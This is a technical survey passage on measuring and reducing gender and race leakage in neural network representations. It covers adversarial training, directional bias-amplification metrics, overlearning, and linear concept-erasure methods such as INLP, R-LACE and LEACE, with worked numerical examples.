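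The adversary's input at *conv5*, the last block of convolutional layers, is the set of grids that ResNet-50 averages into its final 2,048 numbers. At *conv4*, its input is the output of the previous block. When the adversary is applied to the image itself, an additional network darkens parts of the photograph with a mask. This network is trained to keep the photograph close to the original and the objects recognisable while making gender hard to predict.

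| Method | COCO Δ | COCO F1 | imSitu Δ | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 53.8% | 20.5 | 40.1% |
| Faces blacked out | 9.3 | 51.8% | 19.8 | 37.3% |
| People blurred | 8.2 | 50.3% | – | – |
| People blacked out, outline | 6.0 | 48.7% | – | – |
| People blacked out, box | 5.3 | 41.8% | 10.1 | 22.8% |
| Adversary at the image | 8.0 | 52.8% | 15.5 | 36.9% |
| Adversary at conv4 | 6.5 | 51.1% | 16.2 | 38.4% |
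| Adversary at conv5 | 4.6 | 52.5% | 6.6 | 37.9% |
| Balanced data (α = 1) | 10.4 | 42.9% | 21.6 | 33.9% |
| Balanced data, adversary at conv5 | 2.5 | 39.0% | 4.6 | 30.4% |

Blacking out faces made almost no difference, so the models must have been picking up gender from elsewhere in the photographs. Even with a black box over the whole person, probes correctly predicted gender from the outputs 64.0% of the time on COCO and 63.1% on imSitu. Such a photograph shows only the surroundings and the size and shape of the box. The box also hides whatever the person is holding or doing, which is why F1 fell so far, especially on imSitu. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) treats masking people as a form of "fairness through blindness" and examines how far it is possible to remove gender from photographs.

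The adversary at conv5 did better than any of the masks. On COCO, Δ fell from 9.9 to 4.6 and F1 fell by 1.2 points. On imSitu, Δ fell from 20.5 to 6.6 and F1 fell by 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the layer before the classifier, which lowers both leakage and accuracy. Only the adversarial methods consistently gave a better trade-off than noise. Combining the adversary with balanced data gave the lowest amplification on COCO, 2.5 points. But this lowered F1 to 39.0%, compared with 42.9% for balanced data alone and 53.8% for the original model, so most of the drop came from the balancing.

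The network learned to hide parts of the image. Its masks sometimes darkened the whole person, sometimes only the face, and sometimes clothing, but left objects such as a frisbee or a bench visible.

These results don't depend on the adversary's own score, because Wang and colleagues trained new probes on the outputs. But they did not probe conv5, the layer from which the adversary was meant to remove gender. Gender may have remained there, as race did in Han and colleagues' later experiment with tweets.

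Adversaries have been less effective on newer networks. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2018 measure to imSitu, using the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A classifier trained on CLIP's representations amplified bias by 8.7 points, and an adversary reduced this only to 7.2. Tong and colleagues trained only the layer on top of CLIP, which may be why the adversary had so little effect. CLIP amplified bias by 7.1 points even without any training on imSitu, so much of the problem seems to come from the encoder's earlier training.

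### What the comparison leaves open

The probe for λ_D received only whether each true label applied, while the probe for λ_M received the model's raw score for every label, before the model turned the scores into decisions. For example, a model might give every woman who is cooking a score of 0.9 and every man who is cooking a score of 0.6, and predict "cooking" for anything above 0.5. Its decisions would be the same for both genders, so on balanced photographs they would reveal nothing about gender. But a probe given the scores could identify the gender of every cook, and Δ would be large. Part of the measured amplification may therefore come from gender information in the scores that never changes a decision. This would also help to explain why the imSitu models' outputs revealed more about gender than the true labels did.

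Balancing also shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 photographs to 6,156, and F1 fell by 11 points. Lowering the accuracy of the true labels to match the model's corrects for how many mistakes the weaker model makes, but not for the possibility that a network trained on less data relies more on the surroundings. The right comparison would have been an unbalanced training set of 6,156 photographs. Wang and colleagues also balanced only the data for the second stage of training. The encoder had already learned its features from ImageNet, which they had not balanced, and they then adjusted it at a low learning rate.

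The gender labels were binary and recorded how caption writers or annotators perceived the people in the photographs, who were not asked their gender. If an annotator inferred gender from clothing or the activity, a model that picks up the same cues will seem to leak gender.

Even so, the imSitu result is hard to dismiss, because the balanced set still had 14,684 photographs, F1 fell by only about six points, and probes correctly predicted gender from the outputs three times out of four.

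### Measuring the direction of amplification

The 2017 and 2018 measures each give one figure for bias amplification, which doesn't say whether a person's gender affects the predicted activity or the activity affects the predicted gender. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separated the two directions. For a group z and a task label y, they compare the model with the data in one of two ways:

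- from attribute to label (Z→Y): P(Ŷ = y | Z = z) − P(Y = y | Z = z);
- from label to attribute (Y→Z): P(Ẑ = z | Y = y) − P(Z = z | Y = y).

If a group and a label occur together more often than they would by chance, amplification means that the model predicts the label for that group more often than it occurs in the data. Otherwise, amplification means that the model predicts it less often. Z→Y amplification is the average change over all pairs of group and label, with amplification counted as positive. Suppose that 60% of the women and 20% of the men in the data are cooking, and a model predicts "cooking" for 70% of the women and 15% of the men. Both changes widen the gap, by 10 and 5 points, so Z→Y amplification is 7.5 points.

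The newer measure also corrects an error in how the 2017 measure matched labels to genders. In COCO, 56% of the people in photographs with ovens are men, so the older measure treated ovens as male. But men are 71% of all the people in the collection, so ovens are associated with women. The model strengthened that association, which the older measure counted as a fall in bias. Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the 2017 model predicted "man" more often than men occurred. When they adjusted the threshold for predicting "man" so that the proportions matched, the average amplification on COCO dropped from 4.0 points to 0.1.

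A test of the new measure used a network trained to predict both objects and gender from photographs in which the people were masked. By the 2017 measure, masking raised amplification from 1.0 to 1.9 points. The directional measure showed two opposite effects. Amplification from gender to objects (Z→Y) fell from 0.1 to −0.5 points, since the masks hid much of the person. Amplification from objects to gender (Y→Z) rose from 2.7 to 4.9 points, because the network had to predict gender from the objects. A model that doesn't predict gender has no Y→Z amplification, so masking reduces its amplification.

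On balanced data, however, the directional measure can miss amplification. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men are cooking, and a model predicts "cooking" for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Because neither gender is correlated with cooking in the data, the formula subtracts both changes, +10 and −10 points, and gives zero.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, went back to probes in order to measure direction on balanced data as well. For *directional predictability amplification* from Z to Y, one probe predicts the true labels from gender, and another predicts the model's labels from gender. If their scores are Ψ_D and Ψ_M, then

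DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D).

For the opposite direction, the probes start from the true task labels and predict either the true gender or the model's guess. As in the 2018 measure, random errors are first added to the true values so that they are only as accurate as the model. Dividing the difference between the two probe scores by their sum keeps the result between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to bias that a model adds to nearly unbiased data. A rise in the probe's score from 0 to 0.05 gives a DPA of 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03. Tokas and colleagues also found that the result depends less on the probe's design than a plain difference does.

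They repeated the masking experiment on 6,156 balanced COCO photographs. As they hid more of each person, amplification from Y to Z rose from 0.023 to 0.104 by their measure, DPA, while the 2021 measure stayed at zero. A separate analysis confirmed that the network was relying more on the background. On balanced imSitu data, they used a different method to rank nine networks by how strongly gender influenced the predicted activity. DPA from Z to Y gave the same ranking.

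DPA also has a weakness, because a probe can score well without learning anything from gender. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires a quarter of each, a probe that always predicts "rejected" is right 75% of the time. Ψ_D is then already high, so DPA may understate what a model adds. Tokas and colleagues give a similar hiring example and recommend the 2021 measure for such data. DPA also gives only a total for each direction, so it can't show which activity or object is responsible.

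A combination of labels can be skewed toward a different gender than its individual labels. In imSitu, unloading and being indoors are each associated with men, but unloading indoors is associated with women, who are often handling laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, extended the counting measures to such combinations and retested Wang and colleagues' adversary on COCO. The average change in skew was 17.1 points with the adversary and 14.5 without it, although the 2017 measure for single objects hardly changed. Their measure ignores the sign of each change, so it doesn't show whether the adversary made the skew larger or reversed it.

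Words can indicate gender in the same way. Nair, Tokas and Kerner adapted the directional measure to image captions in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025). They selected captions in which men and women appeared equally often with a bed, a frisbee or an umbrella, but with different verbs. For example, more of the men were lying on the bed and more of the women were sitting on it. Measures that used only gender and object labels showed no bias. A probe given the captions with the gender words masked scored 0.64 when the verbs were split 30 to 20, and 0.89 when they were split 45 to 5, on a scale where 0.5 means no bias.

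## Why networks keep features their task does not need, 2019 to 2020

The 2018 encoders kept information about gender and race even when balancing the training data had removed any direct reward for doing so. The simplest explanation is that the training loss depends only on the network's predictions, so if the final classifier ignores a feature, the loss is the same whether the encoder keeps it or drops it.

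### An indifferent loss

Suppose a hidden representation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is 2 for photographs of cooking and −2 for all others, and h₂ is 1 for women and −1 for men. The classifier computes the score s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ and turns it into a probability of cooking, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). With w₁ set to 1, the table compares balanced photographs with a skewed set in which women are three quarters of the people cooking and a quarter of the others.

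| Second number | Weight w₂ | Loss, balanced | Loss, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everybody | any | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Gender | 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Gender | 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.110 |

On the skewed photographs, giving gender some weight lowers the loss. On the balanced ones it raises the loss, so training pushes w₂ towards zero. But the loss is then exactly what it would be if h₂ were blank. The correction that reaches the encoder depends on

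∂L/∂h₂ = w₂(p − y),

where y is 1 for cooking and 0 otherwise. With w₂ at zero, this is zero for every photograph, and nothing in the loss pushes the encoder to change h₂.

In practice, training often includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that shrinks those that do nothing for the task. However, the weights that compute gender may remain because they also compute something useful, such as the outline of a person's head and shoulders.

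A network may also need an attribute that is independent of the label. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) used a task that requires one in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. The network is shown a board of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, and has to pick the side where the target matches the board's dominant colour. The targets swap sides at random, so the dominant colour alone doesn't predict whether the answer is left or right, but the network can't find the answer without it. In the cooking example, if h₁ were slightly higher for women than for men whatever they were doing, the classifier could use h₂ to correct for the difference, even on balanced data.

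### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, called it *overlearning* when a network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise attributes outside that task. They trained networks on seven datasets and probed the last hidden layer. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Most common answer | Probe | Probe after adversarial training |
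|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Places365 | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Health | Mortality index above zero | Age | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| Twitter | Age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% |
| Yelp | Review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% |

Song and Shmatikov wrongly describe the attributes in several datasets as uncorrelated with the labels, and as neither finer nor coarser versions of them. In FaceScrub, a person's identity determines their gender label, and in another dataset, the type of scene determines whether it is indoors. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, should therefore be 1 for both datasets, but the paper gives 0.044 and 0.052. Those are roughly the values the formula gives if you divide by the larger number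 of categories instead of the smaller. The leakage is still real, because knowing the gender only narrows 500 people down to about half, which is far too little to identify a third of the faces correctly.

UTKFace is the clearest case. Its reported association between gender and race is 0.035, and the same correction would raise it only to about 0.07. Song and Shmatikov trained a small network, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, from scratch on faces of 50 by 50 pixels. Earlier training on other photographs, which may have been a source of the gender information in the ResNet-50 of 2018, therefore can't explain this result.

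They then trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race and probed it for race on faces of four races. The probe's accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0% whichever race they had trained on, almost the same as with the full training set. Race didn't vary in these training sets, so the network could not have gained anything by telling races apart. The features it had learned for recognising gender, or had contained from the start, were enough for the probe to identify race with this accuracy.

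To find out where and when overlearning happens, Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained to classify gender with networks trained to classify race or identity, using a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same images. The lower layers became very similar early in training. On FaceScrub, even the higher layers were similar. They also found that a gender classifier trained on images of 50 people stayed closer to its random starting state than one trained on the same number of images of 500 people, and conjectured that more varied data lead to more general features. But similarity between layers doesn't measure how well a probe can predict race. They did not probe the lower layers, or the network before training, so we can't tell how much of the probe's 62.2% accuracy was due to training.

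### Is overlearning intrinsic?

Adversarial training on UTKFace reduced the race probe's accuracy to 53.3% and barely changed gender accuracy (90.4% before, 90.2% after). Song and Shmatikov recovered much of the lost signal by training a separate network to predict race, then training a transformation to turn each censored representation into an approximation of that network's representation of the same face. A probe on the transformed representations reached 59.4%. Transforming a representation can't add information about the face, so the censored representations must have contained more information about race than the first probe found.

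On FaceScrub, censoring any of the three convolutional layers with the strongest adversary reduced gender accuracy by 20 to 45 points, in the worst case to the level of guessing. Censoring either of the two later layers reduced accuracy by less than a point, but the earlier layers remained a good starting point for a network that identifies people.

From these failures, Song and Shmatikov concluded that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks. There may be no set of features, for example, that reveals the gender of a face accurately but not its race. But their own results include a counterexample for a different task, classifying Places365 scenes as indoor or outdoor. Besides the adversary, they tried a method that limits how much a representation contains about the input as a whole. With this method, the probe named the type of scene with only 2.3% accuracy, while accuracy on the main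 task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. Knowing whether a scene is indoors roughly doubles the 1.4% chance of guessing its type, so the probe recovered nothing beyond the indoor/outdoor label. Their transformation raised the probe's accuracy only to 3.1%.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) treated the question mathematically in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. If the input fully determines the label, the label itself can serve as a representation that reveals nothing more. Such a task doesn't require overlearning, so any that occurs comes from how we build and train the network.

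The result changes if labels are uncertain, so that every label has some probability for every input, as with judgements of whether a face is smiling. Suppose a representation raises the chance of guessing the label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Stadler and colleagues prove that the representation then leaks some attribute at least as much. Somebody who already knows the recorded label is at least 1.8 times as likely to guess this attribute correctly if they also see the representation. This is because a representation can only help with an uncertain label by revealing something about the input, and the recorded label doesn't reveal all of that.

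Stadler and colleagues' theorem implies that a useful representation of uncertain labels must reveal something beyond those labels, and they confirmed this on a dataset of faces with 12 attributes. For every task, the representation leaked more about at least one other attribute than it helped with the task. When they censored the attribute that leaked most, another leaked instead. But the theorem doesn't determine which attribute leaks, and nobody has shown that it must be race. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that hiding one chosen attribute is sometimes possible.

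### Features present before training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed both untrained and trained networks. They made images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They chose training sets in which these three features were independent, as label and attribute are in jointly balanced data. They trained AlexNet (an older image network) and ResNet-50 to recognise one of the features and used linear probes to look for the other two.

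Before any training, a probe could read colour, shape and texture from the upper layers well above chance. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it read colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well. This is possible because a filter with random weights still responds differently to red and blue patches. In a second set of images, which showed large letters made up of small ones, a probe identified either letter more than 60% of the time from the same layer, where chance was 4.3%.

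Training made the target feature easier to decode and the other features harder to decode, but accuracy on the others stayed above chance. The loss neither rewards nor penalizes keeping those other features, which explains why they remained but not why they became harder to decode. That probably happened because training changes the weights to better represent the target feature, and some of the other information is lost as a result.

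A feature's correlation with the target had surprisingly little effect on how well the feature could be read from the network. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often a second feature matched the target, from no more than chance to 90% of the time, and its readability stayed roughly constant until the correlation was very high. Similarly, in the tweet experiments, the probe for age did about as well on the balanced encoder as on the one trained with an 80/20 skew.

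How easily a network can compute a feature mattered more. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks relied more on the one that had been easier to read from the untrained network. Another experiment used lists of 32 zeros and ones containing an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and a hard one, which needs several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network relied on the easy one when that matched the label 80% of the time. Even when the easy feature was uncorrelated with the label, a probe could read it from the last hidden layer fairly accurately, but it could read the hard feature only when the network was using it.

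Race and gender may be easy features in photographs because skin, hair and clothes cover large areas of the picture. This is a guess, since these experiments used only artificial data.

### The argument that training compresses

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give a reason to expect the opposite. They call a property a *nuisance* if it affects the input but is independent of the task label, which is exactly what joint balancing makes of gender. A representation H is *sufficient* if it contains everything that the input X reveals about the label Y, and *minimal* if it contains as little about the input as a sufficient representation can. For a sufficient representation and a nuisance Z, they prove that

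I(H;Z) ≤ I(H;X) − I(X;Y).

Suppose that half of the photographs show cooking and that each photograph makes clear whether it does, so the label carries one bit. If H contains one bit about the photograph, the right-hand side is zero and H contains nothing about gender. If H contains three bits, up to two can be about nuisances, and gender takes only one.

Whether training on balanced data removes gender from a network's representations depends on whether it makes them minimal, meaning that they keep only the information the task needs. Achille and Soatto argued that narrow layers, added noise and the randomness of training on small batches all help make representations minimal. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported in 2017 that small networks first gain information about the input and then lose it over a long phase of training.

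*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reproduced that second phase in networks with the tanh activation function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, but not in networks with the more common ReLU. The phase also appeared when every training step used the whole dataset, so the randomness of small batches was not the cause. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks compress from some random starting points but not from others. The measurement is part of the problem, because the mutual information between input and layer is meaningless in a network without noise, as *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved. The earlier estimates had instead tracked how closely examples of the same class cluster together.

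For gender, what happens to the information the task does not need matters more than the total amount of information. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 did not. During training, the network's information about the whole input kept growing, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell.

Kleinman and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into two arbitrary groups, trained the network to name the group, and measured how well a second, smaller network could predict the original class from the last hidden layer. By about the hundredth pass through the data, the smaller network could extract nothing about the class beyond what the group implied. This happened only with batches of 128 photographs or fewer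 and a high learning rate; with larger batches or a learning rate of 0.01, the extra information remained. Ordinary training settings can therefore determine whether a network keeps a feature it doesn't need, which is consistent with later researchers finding that balanced training made the attribute unreadable in some cases.

A network may keep features its task does not need even when its representations seem to have collapsed. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 until the representations of each pair had nearly collapsed into a single point. They then searched for two clusters within each pair, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the clusters they found. It identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy on new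 photographs, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The differences between airplanes and dogs remained, though they were tiny compared with the differences between pairs. An insensitive probe could miss such small differences, which may partly explain why Kleinman and colleagues found nothing left, although the two experiments also grouped the classes differently.

Neither experiment perfectly models gender in balanced data. A network that has to answer "airplane or dog" probably needs to recognise both, whereas a network can recognise cooking without recognising gender.

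### Starting from a pretrained encoder

Compression also depends on the network's initial weights. When Kleinman and colleagues trained small networks on the coloured boards from random weights, the last layer ended up with almost no information about the dominant colour. When they first trained the same networks to name the colour and then switched to the left-or-right task, some of the colour information remained permanently.

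Most people now start from an encoder that somebody else trained for general use. That training has no single task label that gender could be independent of, and balancing the data for a later task can't undo the earlier training. If the encoder stays frozen, balancing can't change its representation at all.

Recent medical encoders retain demographic information. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) trained a random forest to predict sex from the brain-scan representations of five encoders, none of which had been trained to predict it. Averaged over the two sexes, accuracy on people the random forest had not seen ranged from 68% to 91% on one dataset and from 69% to 95% on another, with chance at 50%. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used linear probes to read sex, age and race from chest X-ray representations.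 They included DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, for comparison with the medical encoders.

These encoders lose information, but apparently more because of their design than because training removes irrelevant information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well small patches of each layer's input could be reconstructed from its output in nine image networks. The best predictor was the number of independent directions of variation that a layer must fit into its outputs. In ResNet-50, layers that expand the representation preserved their input almost perfectly at every depth. Training changed how well inputs could be reconstructed compared with random weights, but the effect varied between networks.

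The results of probing these encoders also depend on the type of probe. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a classifier that compares each patient with the most similar ones predicted race hardly better than chance from almost all the encoders, and a linear probe failed on some of them. A small neural network could still predict race from the same representations.

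## Removing an attribute by linear projection, 2019 to 2025

One can edit the representations a frozen encoder produces without retraining it. The simplest edit is to find the direction in which the representations vary with gender and remove the variation along it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested an early version of this edit and found that it left most of the gender information in place.

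### What the gender direction leaves behind

Gonen and Goldberg worked with word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for single words. A program learns them from large amounts of text, so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had shown that a widely used set of vectors, trained on news articles, completes the analogy in their title as it stands. They also proposed a remedy:

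1. Subtract the vectors of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and compute the direction that the ten differences have most in common.
2. Remove the component along this direction from every word that is not gendered by definition, as "mother" is.
3. Adjust dozens of gendered pairs so that every neutral word is equally close to both members of each pair.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's bias by its component along the difference between "he" and "she", and by this measure the remedy works.

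Gonen and Goldberg tested whether the rest of the vector still carried information about gender. They dropped the words that are gendered by definition and labelled the remaining 26,189 "male" or "female" by their component along the gender direction in the original vectors. They then used k-means clustering, without the labels, to split the edited vectors of the 500 most extreme words on each side (such as "petite" and "sassy", or "rookie" and "burly") into two groups. The groups matched the labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also took the 2,500 most extreme words on each side and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of these 5,000 words. It labelled 88.9% of the other 4,000 correctly, compared with 98.3% on the original vectors. A second method, which trains new word vectors so that gender is concentrated in one number that users can drop, did worse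 on this test, with the classifier labelling 96.5% of the words correctly.

The edit fails because it leaves most distances between words as they were. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Some of this closeness comes from meaning, since "chemist" should be near other scientific words whoever works in science. But a classifier that has learned to give "receptionist" a lower score will also give "nurse" a lower score, whether or not the vectors have a component along the gender direction. The clustering result also shows that a linear rule could still tell the two sets of words apart, because k-means always separates two clusters with a flat boundary.

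### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stopped choosing the directions by hand and let classifiers find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove each vector's component along w, replacing x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The classifier now computes the same score for everybody.
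3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

If the attribute has two values, each round removes one dimension. Thirty-five rounds were run on GloVe, another standard set of word vectors, using 7,500 male-associated, 7,500 female-associated and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and k-means clusters no longer matched gender. Ten rounds lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked differences such as "woman" minus "man" lowered it only to 80.7%, so much of the improvement comes from using learned directions.

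A small neural network still recovered gender from the fully edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy. The neighbours of profession words had also changed little. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its neighbours that had been male- or female-associated fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

### A game over projections

INLP picks the direction that helps the current classifier most, which need not be the direction whose loss hurts the next classifier most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for the second kind of direction. They set up a game between a linear classifier with weights θ and a projection P that removes k dimensions:

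min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(zₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

The classifier tries to make the loss small and the projection tries to make it large. This resembles training an encoder against an adversary, but the encoder here stays fixed, and the only thing that opposes the classifier is a linear edit of its output. The method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), repeats three steps:

1. Hold P fixed and move θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
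2. Hold θ fixed and move P a little in the direction that raises it.
3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the permitted set.

The set of projections is hard to search in small steps because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore allows all such mixtures during the search. In the experiments, the resulting matrix was still close to a true projection.

On GloVe, removing a single dimension with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 dimensions. At least for linear classifiers, this result contradicts Ravfogel and colleagues' 2020 suggestion that gender was spread over dozens or hundreds of directions.

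"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" also applies R-LACE to the raw pixels of small grey photographs of faces, where the effect of the edit is visible. Removing "glasses" put a faint pair of sunglasses on every face. This hides the attribute as effectively as taking the glasses off would, because R-LACE is only meant to make the two groups indistinguishable to a linear classifier.

### Why equal means are enough

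Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why removing a single direction is enough. A representation has *linear guardedness* for an attribute if no linear classifier can predict the attribute from it with a lower loss than a constant guess. They proved that this holds exactly when all groups have the same mean representation.

The proof for two groups uses little more than the definition of an average. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the share of women, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean representations of women and men.

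*If the means are equal, no linear classifier beats a constant guess.* A linear classifier gives each person a score w·x + b. The average score is w·μ₁ + b among women and w·μ₀ + b among men, so equal means give both groups the same average score. The usual losses are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the score, so the average loss over a group's scores is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. Giving everybody that average score, which is a constant guess, would therefore do at least as well as the classifier in both groups.

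*If the means differ, some linear classifier helps.* Start from the best constant guess, which gives everybody a probability p of being a woman, with all weights w at zero. For the logistic loss used in the earlier cooking example, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is then

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X,Z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the means differ, this is not zero, so moving w slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, and the constant guess is therefore not the best linear classifier.

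It also follows from the formula that a linear edit P produces linear guardedness exactly when P·Cov(X,Z) = 0. With two groups, this means that the edit gives both groups the same mean.

The guarantee is about loss, so a linear rule can still be more accurate than chance. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is 1 for three quarters of the women and −3 for the rest, and −1 for three quarters of the men and 3 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of zero, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero and gives everyone the same prediction. Yet the rule "woman if the number is positive" is right 75% of the time. A model that accepted people by this rule would accept 75% of the women and 25% of the men. Linear guardedness equalises the groups' average scores, which is weaker than demographic parity.

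### From plain projection to LEACE

A small example shows why INLP needs so many rounds. Suppose a representation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and half the people are women. The women's mean is (1, 0) and the men's is (−1, 0). Over everybody together, each number has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Only x₁ differs between the groups on average, but a linear classifier fitted by least squares also uses x₂, because the two numbers share some random variation and subtracting part of x₂ cancels it. The classifier's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which here gives the direction (2, −1). INLP removes this direction, which leaves the women's mean at (0.2, 0.4) and the men's at (−0.2, −0.4). The means still differ, so a second round removes the only remaining dimension. This leaves nothing of the representation, although removing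 x₁ alone would have made the means equal.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed projecting out the direction between the two groups' means. On word vectors, one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better on a test of associations between names and stereotyped words, perhaps because it removes so much other information.

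In the example, plain projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). The mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 2. A smaller change is possible because x₂ carries some information about x₁ that is unrelated to the difference between the groups. Any linear edit that equalises the means must replace each coordinate with a multiple of x₂, giving (a·x₂, b·x₂). The change is smallest when b is 1 and a·x₂ is the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. This makes a the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂, or ½. The result is (x₂/2, x₂), and the mean squared change falls to 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

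LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) computes this smallest edit for any number of dimensions:

r(x) = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2}(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation, and P is the projection onto the column space of Σ^{−1/2}Cov(X,Z). The steps are:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by Σ^{−1/2}. This "whitens" the data, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated.
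2. Find the part of the whitened vector that is correlated with the attribute.
3. Multiply that part by Σ^{1/2} to undo the whitening, and subtract it from the original vector.

If the attribute has two values and c stands for Cov(X,Z), the formula becomes

r(x) = x − c · [c·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c].

In the example, c points along (1, 0), and the edit subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first number. LEACE moves each point parallel to the line between the means, but the score that a least-squares classifier would use determines how far the point moves.

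| Edit | Result | Means equal? | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 · (1, 2) | no | 1.2 |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) | yes | 4 |
| Plain projection | (0, x₂) | yes | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | yes | 1.5 |

Belrose and colleagues proved that the same edit is the smallest however one weights the dimensions when measuring its size. It needs the attribute's labels only to compute μ, Σ and c, and then works on people whose gender nobody has recorded. If everyone's label is available, a smaller edit is possible. In the example, subtracting 1 from every woman's x₁ and adding 1 to every man's gives a mean squared change of 1.

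### Biographies and professions

The standard test for these methods is Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from the web in 2019. The task is to predict a person's profession from 28 options, and the protected attribute is gender. Ravfogel and colleagues could still retrieve 393,423 of the biographies in 2020. The data are far from balanced, since many professions consist mostly of men or mostly of women.

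The usual measure of bias is the true-positive-rate gap, which is the share of women in a profession whose profession the model predicts correctly, minus the same share for men. The root mean square of the gaps over all professions gives a single figure. Equalised odds requires every gap to be zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that the gap rises with the percentage of women in a profession, so models predict women's professions relatively better where women are common.

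Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP and R-LACE on representations from BERT, a pretrained language model. They left BERT frozen and trained only a linear classifier to predict profession from the edited representations.

| Edit | Linear gender probe | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
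| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

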